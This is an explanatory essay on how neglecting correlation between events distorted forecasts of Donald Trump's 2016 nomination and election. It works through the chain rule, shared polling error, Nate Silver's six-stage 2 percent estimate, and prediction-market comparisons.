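# Neglected correlation in forecasts of the 2016 US presidential nomination and election

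## Joint probabilities, polling errors and how a president is chosen

A forecaster neglects correlation when he calculates the chance that several events will all happen as if they were unrelated, or less related than they are. Critics have found this mistake in forecasts about Donald Trump's first campaign for the US presidency. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. In November 2016 several forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 98 or 99 percent chance of beating him. Trump won the nomination and then the election. Whether neglected correlation explains either miss depends on how the forecasters calculated these probabilities. Following their calculations requires a little probability theory and an outline of how American elections work.

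### The chain rule and independence

The joint probability of several events is the chance that they all happen. The conditional probability of B given A is the chance of B once A has happened. By definition it equals the joint probability of A and B divided by the probability of A, provided A is possible at all. Rearranging that definition gives the chain rule, which for three events reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

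The rule always holds, because no assumption about the events goes into it. Write each conditional probability as a fraction and the right-hand side becomes

P(A) × P(A and B)/P(A) × P(A and B and C)/P(A and B)

where everything cancels except P(A and B and C). The same cancellation works for six events or sixty.

A simpler product, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), leaves the conditions out. Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the chance of the other. For a longer list, learning that any number of the events happened must not change the chance of any of the rest. If the events are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the two products agree. Otherwise, the simpler one may be wrong. A forecaster can therefore multiply a string of probabilities, provided each is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

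When two fair coins are tossed, heads on one doesn't change the chance of heads on the other, so the chance of two heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses two biased coins instead. Coin A lands heads 90 percent of the time and coin B 10 percent. Someone picks one at random, without knowing which, and tosses it repeatedly. Each toss, considered by itself, has a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 chance of heads, as with a fair coin. But the chance of two heads is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41, because a first head makes it likely that the coin is A and so raises the chance of a second head from 0.5 to 0.82. The gap widens with longer runs. The chance of three heads is 0.365, compared with 0.125 from simple multiplication, and the chance of six is about 0.27, compared with 0.016.

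This is positive dependence, which means that if one event happens, the other is more likely. The tosses are dependent because they share a common cause (which coin it is) that shifts all their chances together, not because any toss influences another. For anyone who knows which coin it is, the tosses are independent again.

The cause has to be both shared and unknown. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of A coins and B coins, and someone draws a coin, tosses it, puts it back and draws again for the second toss. The tosses are independent even though the coins are biased, and the chance of two heads is 0.25. Now suppose the bag was filled with either only A coins or only B coins, with an even chance of each. Two coins drawn separately from that bag behave like one coin tossed twice, because they share an unknown, the type of coin in the bag, and the chance of two heads is 0.41 again.

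Positive dependence makes outcomes more likely to match. With the unknown coin, the chance of two heads is 0.41, the chance of two tails is also 0.41, and the chance of one of each is only 0.18. The chance of at least one head is therefore 0.59, compared with 0.75 for fair coins. Someone who neglects the dependence will underestimate the chance that every event happens and overestimate the chance that at least one does.

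### Two kinds of polling error

A poll asks only some of the voters, so by chance its sample will lean a little one way or the other. This sampling error shrinks as the number of respondents grows, and pooling several polls reduces it in much the same way. The margin of error that pollsters publish usually covers only sampling error, and is about 3.5 percentage points either way for 800 respondents.

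Shared polling error, which statisticians also call systematic or correlated error, is a miss in the same direction across many polls or many states. Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium, a poll-aggregation site, compares it to a scale that shows some weight with nothing on it. Averaging twenty readings from that scale does not remove the error.

The arithmetic is short. Let each of n polls have its own independent error with standard deviation s (a measure of the error's typical size), and let all of them share one further error with standard deviation b. The standard deviation of the error in their average is then

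√(s²/n + b²)

The first term shrinks toward zero as n grows, while the second does not change. A published margin of 3.5 points implies an s of about 1.75. If b is 2 points, the typical error is 2.7 points for a single poll, 2.05 for an average of sixteen polls, and 2.01 for an average of a hundred. After the first dozen or so polls, more polling barely reduces the total error, but the average looks very precise because the sampling error alone has fallen to a fraction of a point.

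*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) estimates the size of b by comparing 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014 with the results. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins imply. Part of this was error shared by all the polls of a race, which averaged 2.1 points in US Senate races, 2.3 in governors' races and 1.2 in presidential races. These are errors in one candidate's share of the two-party vote; the error in a candidate's lead is double. The paper also tests whether noisier individual polls could explain the pattern, by simulating polls with no shared error and twice the ordinary sampling variance. The simulated averages were still closer to the results than the real averages were, most clearly in the Senate and governors' races.

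Presidential polls thus had the best record, and a forecaster who studied it before 2016 would have had reason to expect a shared error, but not an especially big one. He could not have predicted its direction from past errors, which centred near zero across all the races, with no lasting tilt towards either party. He therefore could not subtract the shared error in advance and, like the person holding the unknown coin, could only widen his uncertainty.

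Pollsters tend to make the same errors because they struggle to reach the same kinds of people, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and apply similar corrections for people who do not answer. *Simulating Election Poll Bias and Variance*, a chapter of the Data 100 textbook, gives an example from 2016. Highly educated voters were more willing to take part in polls and also tended to prefer Clinton. One online poll adjusted for education but put everyone with a college degree in a single group. Separating out people with advanced degrees would have lowered Clinton's figure by half a point. Any pollster who adjusted for education too coarsely, in any state, would err in the same way.

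That last step, from polls within a state to polls in different states, matters most for a presidential forecast. The averages above describe races one at a time. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that changes in the vote from one election to the next tend to be similar across states, so a candidate who beats expectations in one state will on average beat them elsewhere. The correlation can be stronger between similar neighbours, such as their example of North and South Dakota.

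### From state contests to a nominee and a president

Each major party picks its candidate through a series of state contests spread over several months. The two main forms are the primary, an ordinary ballot run by election officials, and the caucus, a local party meeting where supporters register a preference, often in public (Congressional Research Service, *The Presidential Nominating Process and the National Party Conventions, 2016*, 2015). In most states the results decide how many delegates each candidate receives, and these delegates formally nominate the party's candidate at a summer convention. The 2016 calendar opened with Iowa on 1 February and New Hampshire on 9 February. Republican rules required states voting in the first half of March to share out delegates in proportion to the vote, while later states could give them all to the winner. A Republican needed 1,237 of 2,472 delegates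 to win the nomination, according to PBS's *10 things to know about the 2016 democratic and republican national conventions* (2016). Neither party's convention has needed a second ballot since 1952, so in practice the race ends when one candidate has a majority of delegates.

The Electoral College chooses the president. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, and the District of Columbia has three, for a total of 538. A candidate needs 270 to win. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral College*, 48 states and the District give all their electors to the candidate with the most votes, while Maine and Nebraska award two to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. Since a narrow win in a state or district counts as much as a landslide, a candidate can win the presidency with fewer votes nationally than the opponent,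 as Trump did in 2016.

Both forecasts therefore concerned joint events. To be nominated, a candidate has to survive the early contests, keep winning, collect a majority of delegates and have the convention confirm him. A single hidden fact, such as how much the party's voters like him, affects his chances at nearly every step. One result can also directly affect the next. In the 1972 Democratic contest, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, the front-runner Edmund Muskie finished ahead of George McGovern in Iowa but did worse than the press had expected, which damaged his standing. Muskie then won New Hampshire by less than expected, which slowed him further, and McGovern became the nominee.

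In the general election, the joint event was several states going against their polls together. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues list Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin among the swing states that Trump carried. By the figures in the National Archives' *2016 Electoral College Results*, these five had 81 electoral votes and Trump's other states had 225. Without the five he was 45 votes short of a majority, and he needed more than one of them because even Florida had only 29. If the five states' polling errors had been independent, a combination of upsets would have been much less likely than any one upset, but a large shared error makes a second upset far less surprising after the first.

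Accounts of the election often concentrate on Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Given the actual results in every other state, Trump had 260 electoral votes and needed only one of the three, whereas Clinton needed all of them. Positive dependence among these three states alone would therefore have helped Clinton. It helped Trump only across the wider set of states he had to win.

### What one outcome can show about a probability

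A 2 percent event happens about one time in fifty, so Trump's victories do not by themselves prove that anyone's probability was wrong. A single result can disprove only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent, but it is still evidence about other forecasts. Suppose one forecaster had given the eventual winner a 2 percent chance and another 30 percent. The result was fifteen times as probable under the second forecast, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the second by fifteen to one. But the same reasoning would even more strongly favour someone who had said 95 percent with no grounds for it.

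The usual standard for judging probabilities is calibration, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance, for example, should happen about 70 percent of the time. Checking this takes many events. Gelman and colleagues calculate that if ten independent events each have a 70 percent chance, anywhere from five to nine of them happening would be consistent with good calibration. Presidential elections come every four years, so a one-in-twenty surprise should happen about once in 80 years.

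A forecaster who picks the winner 75 percent of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to be 95 percent sure of having a better record than a pundit who flips a coin, according to Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*.

Counting states instead of elections looks like a way out, since each election yields 51 results. It gains little, for the same reason that averaging polls does. In a simplified model with N states, T elections and a correlation ρ between a forecaster's successes in any two states in the same year, Grimmer and colleagues show that the variance of his measured accuracy is

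σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance for a single state. More states shrink only the first term. With a ρ of just 0.2, the 51 results of one election carry as much information as fewer than five independent ones.

Vote shares are more informative than a list of winners because they show the size and direction of each miss, but they still come from one election, with one draw of the shared error. Without waiting a century for more results, anyone can check whether the probabilities multiplied together were conditional on the earlier steps, and whether the allowance for shared error fitted the record of past polls. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that theoretical argument can settle disputes between plausible forecasts, and they are probably right when two careful models differ by a few points. A product that leaves out a known dependence, however, misstates the joint probability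 regardless of who wins.

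## August 2015: a 2 percent chance in six stages

At the start of August 2015, Trump was in the sixth week of a rise that had taken him to first place in national polls of Republican voters. According to the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that analyses American elections, few if any experienced Republican professionals or political reporters thought he could win the nomination. On 6 August, the day of the first Republican debate, Silver published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" on FiveThirtyEight, in which he put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2 percent.

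### Six hurdles at 50 percent each

Silver divided the nomination race into six stages and expected Trump to fail at one of them. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) restates the stages as tasks that any candidate faces, such as keeping attention and withstanding scrutiny. Other accounts from the time describe why sceptics thought Trump in particular would fail.

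1. Free-for-all. In a field of seventeen, a candidate first has to win attention and keep it. Trump had 70 or 80 percent of network news coverage, and Silver's team thought the coverage was lifting his poll numbers, as Fortune (2016) reported. A lead built on coverage might not outlast it.
2. Heightened scrutiny. Voters start to focus on a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, in the description that Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* gives. Trump's support might not survive a closer look.
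3. Iowa and New Hampshire. Support in polls has to turn into votes.
4. Winnowing. Weaker candidates drop out and their supporters move to the survivors. Trump would stay under a ceiling of about 35 percent while someone like Jeb Bush or Chris Christie overtook him, according to the version of this theory in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the GOP flipped its plan to stop Donald Trump*.
5. Delegate accumulation. A candidate can lead the field and still fall short of a majority.
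6. Endgame. Party leaders use whatever means they have left to keep him from the nomination.

Silver explained the 2 percent in a sentence, which HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* reprints. It comes from assuming that Trump has "a 50 percent chance of surviving each subsequent stage of the gantlet". Multiplying six such chances gives

0.5⁶ = 1/64 = 0.0156

or 1.56 percent, which rounds to 2. The answer depends heavily on the figure for each stage. At 60 percent per stage Trump's chance would have been 4.7 percent, at 70 percent about 12, and at 80 percent about 26. So even someone who thought Trump a clear favourite at every single hurdle could have arrived at a low number overall.

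Silver's wording is probably more naturally read as giving conditional probabilities. A candidate can only survive a stage that he has reached, so "surviving each subsequent stage" suggests, for instance, the chance that Trump passes the winnowing once he has come through Iowa and New Hampshire. The passage on the endgame also fits this reading, since it opens with "If Trump made it this far". If all six figures are conditional in this sense, the chain rule permits multiplying them, and only the figures themselves could be wrong.

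On the other hand, Silver gave the same 50 percent to hurdles as different as a season of debates and a party convention. If he had worked out how much each success would improve Trump's chances at the next stage, he would have been unlikely to reach the same number every time. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver later said FiveThirtyEight's early figures were subjective odds and did not come from a statistical model.

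The conditional reading commits the forecaster to specific later forecasts, which anyone could compare with events as the campaign went on. If each remaining stage is a coin flip, Trump's chance should double every time he passes one, to 3.1 percent after the first stage, 6.3 after the second, 12.5 after the third, 25 after the fourth and 50 after the fifth.

### The theory behind the endgame

For the last stage Silver relied on *The Party Decides*, a 2008 book by Hans Noel and three other political scientists. In Silver's summary of the book, a party wants a nominee who is electable and can be relied on to carry out its agenda in office. Silver found it hard to think of a candidate who did worse than Trump on both counts. Trump was very unpopular with independent voters, and he had once supported abortion rights and universal health care.

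Noel explains the theory in *The Party Decides*, a set of lecture slides named after the book. Since 1972, voters in primaries and caucuses have chosen most of the delegates, so party leaders can no longer pick the nominee themselves. But the party, which for Noel includes allied groups and activists as well as officials, still tries to control the choice. During the "invisible primary", the period before anyone votes, these groups and individuals compare the candidates and try to settle on one. They then help that candidate win by signalling their preference to voters and supplying money and information. To measure the party's preference separately from the voters', the researchers use endorsements rather than polls or votes. They count endorsements made up to the day before the Iowa caucuses and give more weight to those that matter more politically.

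Noel applied the theory to Trump on 16 July 2015, three weeks before Silver's article, and concluded that he had "literally no chance of winning". Noel thought party leaders had enough influence to stop Trump even on the weakest reading of the book. "No chance" was a strong conclusion to draw from the record, since the slides chart endorsements in only thirteen contests, between 1980 and 2012. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from an unbroken run, puts the chance of an exception after n successes at 1/(n + 2). Even if the party had got its way in all thirteen contests, the rule would still give a one in fifteen chance of an exception in the next.

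Silver was far less absolute than Noel. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance in the endgame, if Trump got that far, even against a party determined to stop him. Anyone who fully believed the theory would have put that chance much lower. Silver's overall estimate was only 2 percent because Trump had to get through five other stages first.

The theory applies before the endgame too. If party leaders can direct money and endorsements to a rival, they can also hurt Trump in the early states and during the winnowing. If they can't, because they are divided or voters ignore them, Trump's chances improve at all of these stages together.

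### Objections before the outcome was known

Some readers noticed the weak point in Silver's estimate within weeks. In an online discussion late that summer, one said they had trusted the 2 percent because of Silver's record, but trusted it less after reading how he had reached it. They asked whether any of his earlier successes had come from listing some possibilities and treating each one as a coin flip. Participants also argued about Scott Adams, the cartoonist, who gave Trump a 98 percent chance. Some thought Adams was mocking Silver, since 98 is Silver's figure subtracted from 100. One commenter rejected both numbers. Another objected to Silver's comparison of Trump with Herman Cain, a businessman who had briefly led the Republican polls four years earlier, and thought it showed that Silver had misunderstood what kind of candidate Trump was. None of them worked out an estimate of their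 own, and at least one still preferred Silver's analysis to Adams's because of the two men's records.

In *Nate Silver, I Have a Few Quibbles*, posted on 12 August 2015, a blogger thought the sceptics were probably right about Trump. But he had already picked out several moments that should have made Trump's support collapse, and none had done any real damage.

In early January 2016, before anyone had voted, Sam Wang wrote for the Princeton Election Consortium that he too had been overly pessimistic about Trump in July, because Trump's unfavourable ratings had misled him. He then examined how well a candidate's rank in the polls predicts whether he will become the nominee. For six nominees from 2000 to 2012, he tabulated where each had stood nationally, in Iowa and in New Hampshire at about the same point in the race. In nearly all cases the eventual nominee was first or second. Trump was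 first nationally, second in Iowa and first in New Hampshire, and no other Republican ranked first or second in all three. His national lead of 20 points matched Al Gore's before the 2000 contest. In Wang's table only one lead of that size had been reversed, Clinton's over Barack Obama in the 2008 race.

Six past nominees are too few to yield a probability, and Wang did not calculate one. He called Trump the most likely nominee if 2016 followed the earlier pattern, but added that Trump, unlike those nominees, lacked the national party's support. But Wang's table compared Trump with his rivals for the nomination, evidence that Silver's stages left out.

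On 22 January Wang (2016), in *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, also asked why analysts who worked with data had been slow to accept the polls. By then, he wrote, the polls pointed to Trump, while the traditional signs of a strong candidate, such as endorsements and fund-raising, pointed to someone else. Analysts committed to *The Party Decides* found the polls hard to accept. He thought the six-stages article now read like the punditry that data analysts were supposed to improve on. Wang acknowledged that he could err too, and recalled missing the Republican wave of 2014.

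In February, two writers whom Noel quotes raised a different problem: the forecasts themselves may have made the party less likely to act. Dan Drezner, a political scientist, suggested that Republican leaders had read the same confident analyses and concluded that they did not need to do anything about Trump. The journalist Matt Yglesias similarly argued that the theory had kept people from panicking, although its predictions required a little panic. This was only a hypothesis, but it illustrates how success at an early stage can fail to trigger the resistance that a forecaster has counted on at a later one.

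### Silver's later figures

Silver raised his estimate several times over the autumn and winter. The table compares his figures with those the coin-flip schedule would give. The stages had no exact end dates, so the second column shows the largest number of stages Trump could have passed by each date.

| Date | Stages passed | Coin-flip schedule | Silver's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2015 | none | 1.6% | 2% |
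| mid-September 2015 | at most one | at most 3.1% | about 5% |
| November 2015 | at most two | at most 6.3% | above 0, "considerably less than 20 percent" |
| early January 2016 | at most two | at most 6.3% | 8 to 10%; also 12 or 13% |

The September figure comes from a CNN interview, transcribed in Grabien's *Nate Silver*, in which Silver gave Ben Carson, a retired surgeon, about the same chance as Trump. His reasons were that no candidate like either man had ever won a nomination and that polls taken five months before Iowa had historically revealed very little. Rudy Giuliani had led at a similar point before the 2008 contest and Rick Perry before the 2012 one, and both had lost.

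In November he added an argument about who was answering the polls. Trump had 25 to 30 percent support among the roughly 25 percent of Americans who called themselves Republicans, or 6 to 8 percent of the electorate. Many of those people might never vote in a primary, and those who did vote tended to decide late. In the last four competitive contests in each state, 65 percent of Iowa caucus-goers and 71 percent of New Hampshire voters decided in the final month, according to WHYY's *Fear not, Trump will still crash and burn in the '16 primaries*.

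These were good reasons to distrust Trump's lead. But late deciders can move towards the front-runner as well as away from him, and uninformative polls are no reason to rate the leader below his rivals. To justify a chance as low as 5 percent, Silver also needed the lack of precedent and the theory that the party would stop Trump.

Silver told Adweek in early January that Trump's chances were perhaps 10 percent, or perhaps 8, as The Forward's *Nate Silver Says Trump More Likely Nominee Than Sanders* reports. Morris gives 12 or 13 percent for the same month. With four stages left, an overall chance of 10 percent means an average of 56 percent per stage, and 13 percent means 60. Silver had therefore raised his estimate slightly faster than his own schedule implied. After five months in which Trump kept his lead, Silver's average chance for each remaining stage had risen from 50 percent to at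 most 60.

A note that Silver added to the August article in December may explain why. According to Business Insider's *Nate Silver*, he wrote that the most difficult hurdles were still to come. He was describing the later stages for a candidate who had already passed the earlier ones, so by then he was thinking conditionally, but he did not believe that Trump's survival so far was much evidence of what would happen next.

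Once voting began, Ted Cruz, a senator from Texas, won Iowa, with Trump second, and Trump won New Hampshire. Whether Trump had passed the third stage depended on how that stage was defined, since he had neither clearly survived nor clearly failed. The Iowa defeat did not end his lead. Five candidates remained by the end of February (The Washington Times, 2016). By early March Trump had 319 delegates, Cruz had 226, and Marco Rubio, a senator from Florida, had 110 (Michigan Public, 2016).

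The winnowing did not go as the sceptics had expected. According to the Christian Science Monitor, Bush stayed in too long, and when he left, his supporters scattered among the remaining candidates, with a few going to Trump. Cruz and Rubio were about equally strong, so neither could unite the opposition. Mitt Romney, John McCain and some of the party's wealthiest donors then wanted several rivals to stay in, rather than one, and win enough states between them to deny Trump a majority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP aims for a Hail Mary pass against Trump* (2016). If no candidate won a majority on the convention's first ballot, delegates would become free to vote for anyone. Party leaders were trying to stop Trump, as Silver had predicted, but they began in earnest only after he led in delegates.

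### The market price in March 2016

After the primaries of 15 March, only Trump, Cruz and John Kasich, the governor of Ohio, were still in contention. Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. If he had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of the remaining two, his chance of winning the nomination was now 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, compared this figure with prediction markets in the post that named the multiple-stage fallacy. People in these markets trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. The markets gave Trump a 74 percent chance, which later retellings round to 75. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in August might have been reasonable, but he objected to the logic because nobody watching the race in March thought that Trump still had to get through two more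 stages, each with a 50 percent chance.

David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, ran PredictWise, a site that combined prices from several markets. Rothschild (2016), *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, puts Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74 percent on the morning of 15 March and 80 percent that night. The 80 percent included a 64 percent chance of winning on the first ballot. In the remaining 36 percent of cases, the convention would need more ballots, and Trump would win somewhat under half of them, which added 16 points.

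Silver's list excludes those 16 points, because a candidate who fails to accumulate a majority of delegates has failed the fifth stage. Silver thought bettors overrated Trump's chances on later ballots. On 1 April the betting exchange Betfair gave Trump a 56 percent chance of the nomination and put the chance of the convention needing more than one ballot at 63 percent. A first-ballot win could then account for at most 37 of the 56 points, so bettors must have given Trump about a 30 percent chance of winning if the convention went past the first ballot. Silver called this "probably wrong" and expected Trump to lose in that case (quoted in Political Wire, 2016). Even without the later ballots, the first-ballot figure of 64 percent in mid-March was far above 25 percent.

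The gap did not stay that wide. On PredictIt, another market, Trump fell from 67 to 44 percent in the week to 1 April (Athavaley, 2016, *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*). After he lost Wisconsin on 5 April, PredictWise gave him a 50 percent chance of the nomination, but only a 25 percent chance of winning it on the first ballot (Good Authority, 2016, *Here's what prediction markets think about the Wisconsin results*). For a few days, bettors thus gave the route Silver had described, a majority of delegates followed by confirmation at the convention, the same chance as winning two coin flips. By 17 April, his first-ballot chance was back at 50 percent and his overall chance of nomination was 62 percent (HuffPost, 2016). In early May Trump won Indiana, Cruz and Kasich withdrew, and the contested convention never took place.

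Bettors are an imperfect standard too. In November 2015 they gave Rubio a 45 percent chance of the nomination and Trump a chance in the low twenties, according to GeekWire. But their figure for Trump was about ten times Silver's August figure of 2 percent, and in November Silver still put Trump's chance "considerably" below 20 percent.

The March price tests only the last two of Silver's six factors. It is also an imperfect test of them, because the bettors knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, with a lead in delegates and a divided opposition. In August Silver would have had to average over all the ways he might have got that far, including much weaker ones. Even so, replacing the last two coin flips with the full 74 percent changes the original estimate less than the contrast between 74 and 25 suggests:

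0.5⁴ × 0.74 = 0.046

Trump's chance in August rises from 1.6 percent to 4.6 percent. Reaching 20 percent would also require raising the chance of passing each of the first four stages from 50 percent to about 72 percent.

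## 2016: why the nomination estimate failed

On 18 May 2016, two weeks after Trump's last rivals withdrew, Silver published an essay titled "How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump". Other people also tried to explain why the 2 percent estimate had failed. Some blamed the information Silver had used or ignored, and some blamed how he had combined his six probabilities. Both explanations could be right, but only the second concerns neglected correlation.

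### Subjective odds without a model

Morris reports that Silver thought his biggest mistake was not having a statistical model. FiveThirtyEight had turned hunches into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. It had little data for building a model, because the present system of choosing nominees dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy even after that. Morris adds that Silver might not have done much better by relying more on such a short history.

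Silver still wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low and that 10 or 15 percent, which a more rigorous analysis might have given, would have been "entirely appropriate". The MetaFilter discussion *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) reproduces the passage.

Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver about the missing model but objected to his new estimate of 10 to 12 percent, which Wang thought gave the appearance of rigour without the substance. In his view, the figure was high enough to be less embarrassing than 2 percent and low enough to stay credible. Wang doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

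A reader commenting on Wang's post explained where the 10 to 12 percent came from. Silver had counted six or eight earlier candidates whom he considered comparable to Trump, all of whom lost. Laplace's rule gives the next such candidate a 1/8 or 1/10 chance of winning. But the rule assumes at the start that every chance between 0 and 100 percent is equally plausible, which overstates the chance of one candidate in a crowded field. The same reader noted that Silver could have started from an average of one in sixteen, since there were roughly sixteen candidates. One way to do this is to add one imaginary winner and fifteen imaginary losers to the record, which gives 1/22 or 1/24, between 4 and 5 percent. That is close to Silver's estimate in September 2015, so this method alone would not have improved his forecast much.

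The lack of a model explains how a careless number could get into print, but not whether the error was in the subjective odds, the way they were combined, or both. Silver's revised range of 10 to 15 percent narrows the question. With six equal stages, Trump would need a 68 percent chance at each to reach 10 percent overall, and a 73 percent chance at each to reach 15 percent. If the revised range was right, Silver's original 50 percent was about 20 points too low per stage.

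### Polls and punditry

Two weeks before Silver's essay, Wang (2016) argued in *Did data journalism lose* that analysts at FiveThirtyEight and elsewhere went wrong by mixing reports of what the data showed with opinions about what ought to happen. He suspected motivated reasoning, the tendency to reject evidence more readily when it is disagreeable, and had no doubt that FiveThirtyEight's writers found Trump disagreeable. He also said they had treated the theory that the party decides as established fact when it was a hypothesis still open to testing.

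This fits the autumn and winter better than it fits August. By Wang's account, Trump's success might still have proved brief in July 2015, and it became possible to recognise him as a serious contender at some point between then and January. Silver's article came near the start of that period, when the polls had not persuaded Wang either. Just after Trump first took the lead, Wang told a reporter that he would not read Trump's support as a sign "that he is serious", according to Business Insider's *High-profile polling analyst explains why Donald Trump is in a better position*.

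Polls of a nomination race also become more informative as it goes on. In January 2016 the National Constitution Center's *Why January presidential polling numbers can be crucial* looked at four candidates who had led their party's polls in the January of an election year, only two of whom became the nominee. Howard Dean, one of the other two, led the Democrats in January 2004 and collapsed after Iowa. A month later the evidence was much stronger. In Political Wire's *Trump in the Poll Position* (2016), the political scientist Alan Abramowitz pointed out that since 1996 no candidate with a national lead as wide as Trump's after New Hampshire had lost the nomination. He called Trump a solid favourite, with the one reservation that no Republican front-runner since Barry Goldwater in 1964 had met such resistance from party leaders.

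A lead in August deserves less weight than a lead in January. But if about half of January leaders win, polls alone do not justify putting an August leader's chance as low as 2 percent. Silver went that low because of his view of the party. He later told WNYC Studios that he had been sceptical of Trump because a Trump victory would have such large consequences for the Republicans. That was a judgement about how hard the party would fight, and Wang was right that it outweighed the polling in Silver's estimate.

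Forecasters who shared a theory could have made the same mistake about Trump even if they didn't share a dislike of him. Mayer (2015), in *Why Trump*, admits that he did not foresee Trump's rise and adds that most political scientists didn't either. He had placed Trump among the candidates who run for the free publicity and have no realistic chance of winning.

### Seventeen candidates for one nomination

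In July 2016 Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, of the New England Complex Systems Institute, published a short paper on the calculation itself. One of its arguments needs no knowledge of politics. Every candidate faces much the same hurdles. If six coin flips are the right description of Trump's path, they should be roughly right for his rivals too, and then each of the seventeen candidates has a 2 percent chance. But somebody has to win. With the unrounded figure, the seventeen chances add up to

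17 × 1.56 = 27 percent

and the other 73 percent belongs to nobody, apart from a small chance that the party would choose someone who had not run. Seventeen equal candidates would have about 6 percent each. The Bar-Yams concluded that Silver's reasoning was not internally consistent.

Silver applied the six coin flips only to Trump, and he gave reasons for thinking Trump unusually weak. Applying them to every candidate would have been inconsistent, because the chances would not have added up to 100 percent. If Trump has 2 percent, the other sixteen candidates share 98 percent, or a little over 6 percent each on average. A rival with a 63 percent chance of passing each of the six stages has about that average chance of winning. A forecaster can therefore give Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage and his typical rival 63 percent without contradiction. The forecaster can also give Bush or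 Rubio much more than the average and the minor candidates almost nothing.

The argument does establish the weaker point that 50 percent is not a neutral estimate for each stage. With seventeen candidates and six stages, it makes a candidate about a quarter as likely to win as the average member of the field. Anyone who chose 50 percent because they had no reason to lean either way would have rated Trump's chances well below average without meaning to.

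Whether Trump deserved a low estimate depended on the evidence about him. The Bar-Yams thought his rivals, if anything, faced the harder task, because he led them in the polls. But most of the Cook Political Report's professionals thought he couldn't win. If they had been right, a low estimate would have been justified, and the seventeen-candidate argument would not have counted against it.

### A candidate who is either strong or weak

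The Bar-Yams considered dependence between the stages the real problem. A candidate who passes one stage becomes more likely to pass the next, partly because the same qualities help at every stage and partly because victories bring momentum. They did not know how strong this effect was, but argued that it could largely determine the answer and that even a rough estimate had to allow for it.

An invented example, built like the one with the two biased coins, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a candidate is either strong or weak with his party's voters, and nobody yet knows which. He has a 25 percent chance of being strong, in which case he passes each stage with a probability of 95 percent, and a 75 percent chance of being weak, in which case the probability is 35 percent. Given his strength, the stages are independent.

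Take any stage alone, say the fifth, and ask how he would do there without knowing how he did anywhere else. His chance is

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.50

and the same goes for the other five. A forecaster who considered the stages one at a time would correctly write down 50 percent six times. If he then multiplied them, he would get 1.6 percent. The actual chance of passing all six is

0.25 × 0.95⁶ + 0.75 × 0.35⁶ = 0.185

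or 18.5 percent, almost twelve times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the case where the candidate is strong, since a weak one gets through six stages only about once in 540 attempts.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates as he goes. Before the first stage the chance that the candidate is strong is 25 percent. A strong candidate is more likely to pass, so after one success this rises to 0.2375/0.50, or 47.5 percent. His chance at the second stage is therefore

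0.475 × 0.95 + 0.525 × 0.35 = 0.635

Each further success makes it more likely that he is strong, and the next hurdle looks easier.

| Stage | Chance he is strong, on reaching it | Chance of passing it | Chance of having passed every stage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 47.5% | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 77.6% | 24.7% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 87.2% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 91.9% | 19.7% |
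| 6 | 98.0% | 93.8% | 18.5% |

The figures rise down the table only because the forecaster learns more about the candidate, whose strength stays the same throughout. If winning also made the candidate stronger, an effect called momentum, the later figures would be even higher.

The example works even if the candidate is unlikely to be strong. If he has only a 10 percent chance of being strong, and a weak candidate passes each stage 45 percent of the time, his chance of passing any single stage is still 50 percent, and his chance of passing all six is about 8 percent. Six unconditional chances of 50 percent are compatible with any overall chance from 0 to 50 percent. If one hidden fact settles all six stages, the candidate passes either all of them or none, and his overall chance is 50 percent. If success at one stage rules out success at another, his overall chance is 0.

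Peter Bruce, a statistics teacher who discussed the Bar-Yams' paper in Scientific American, notes that dependence between stages can also hurt a candidate, because success at one stage can reduce the odds of success at the next. Trump's early victories would have lowered his chances in the later contests if they had frightened party leaders into uniting behind a single rival.

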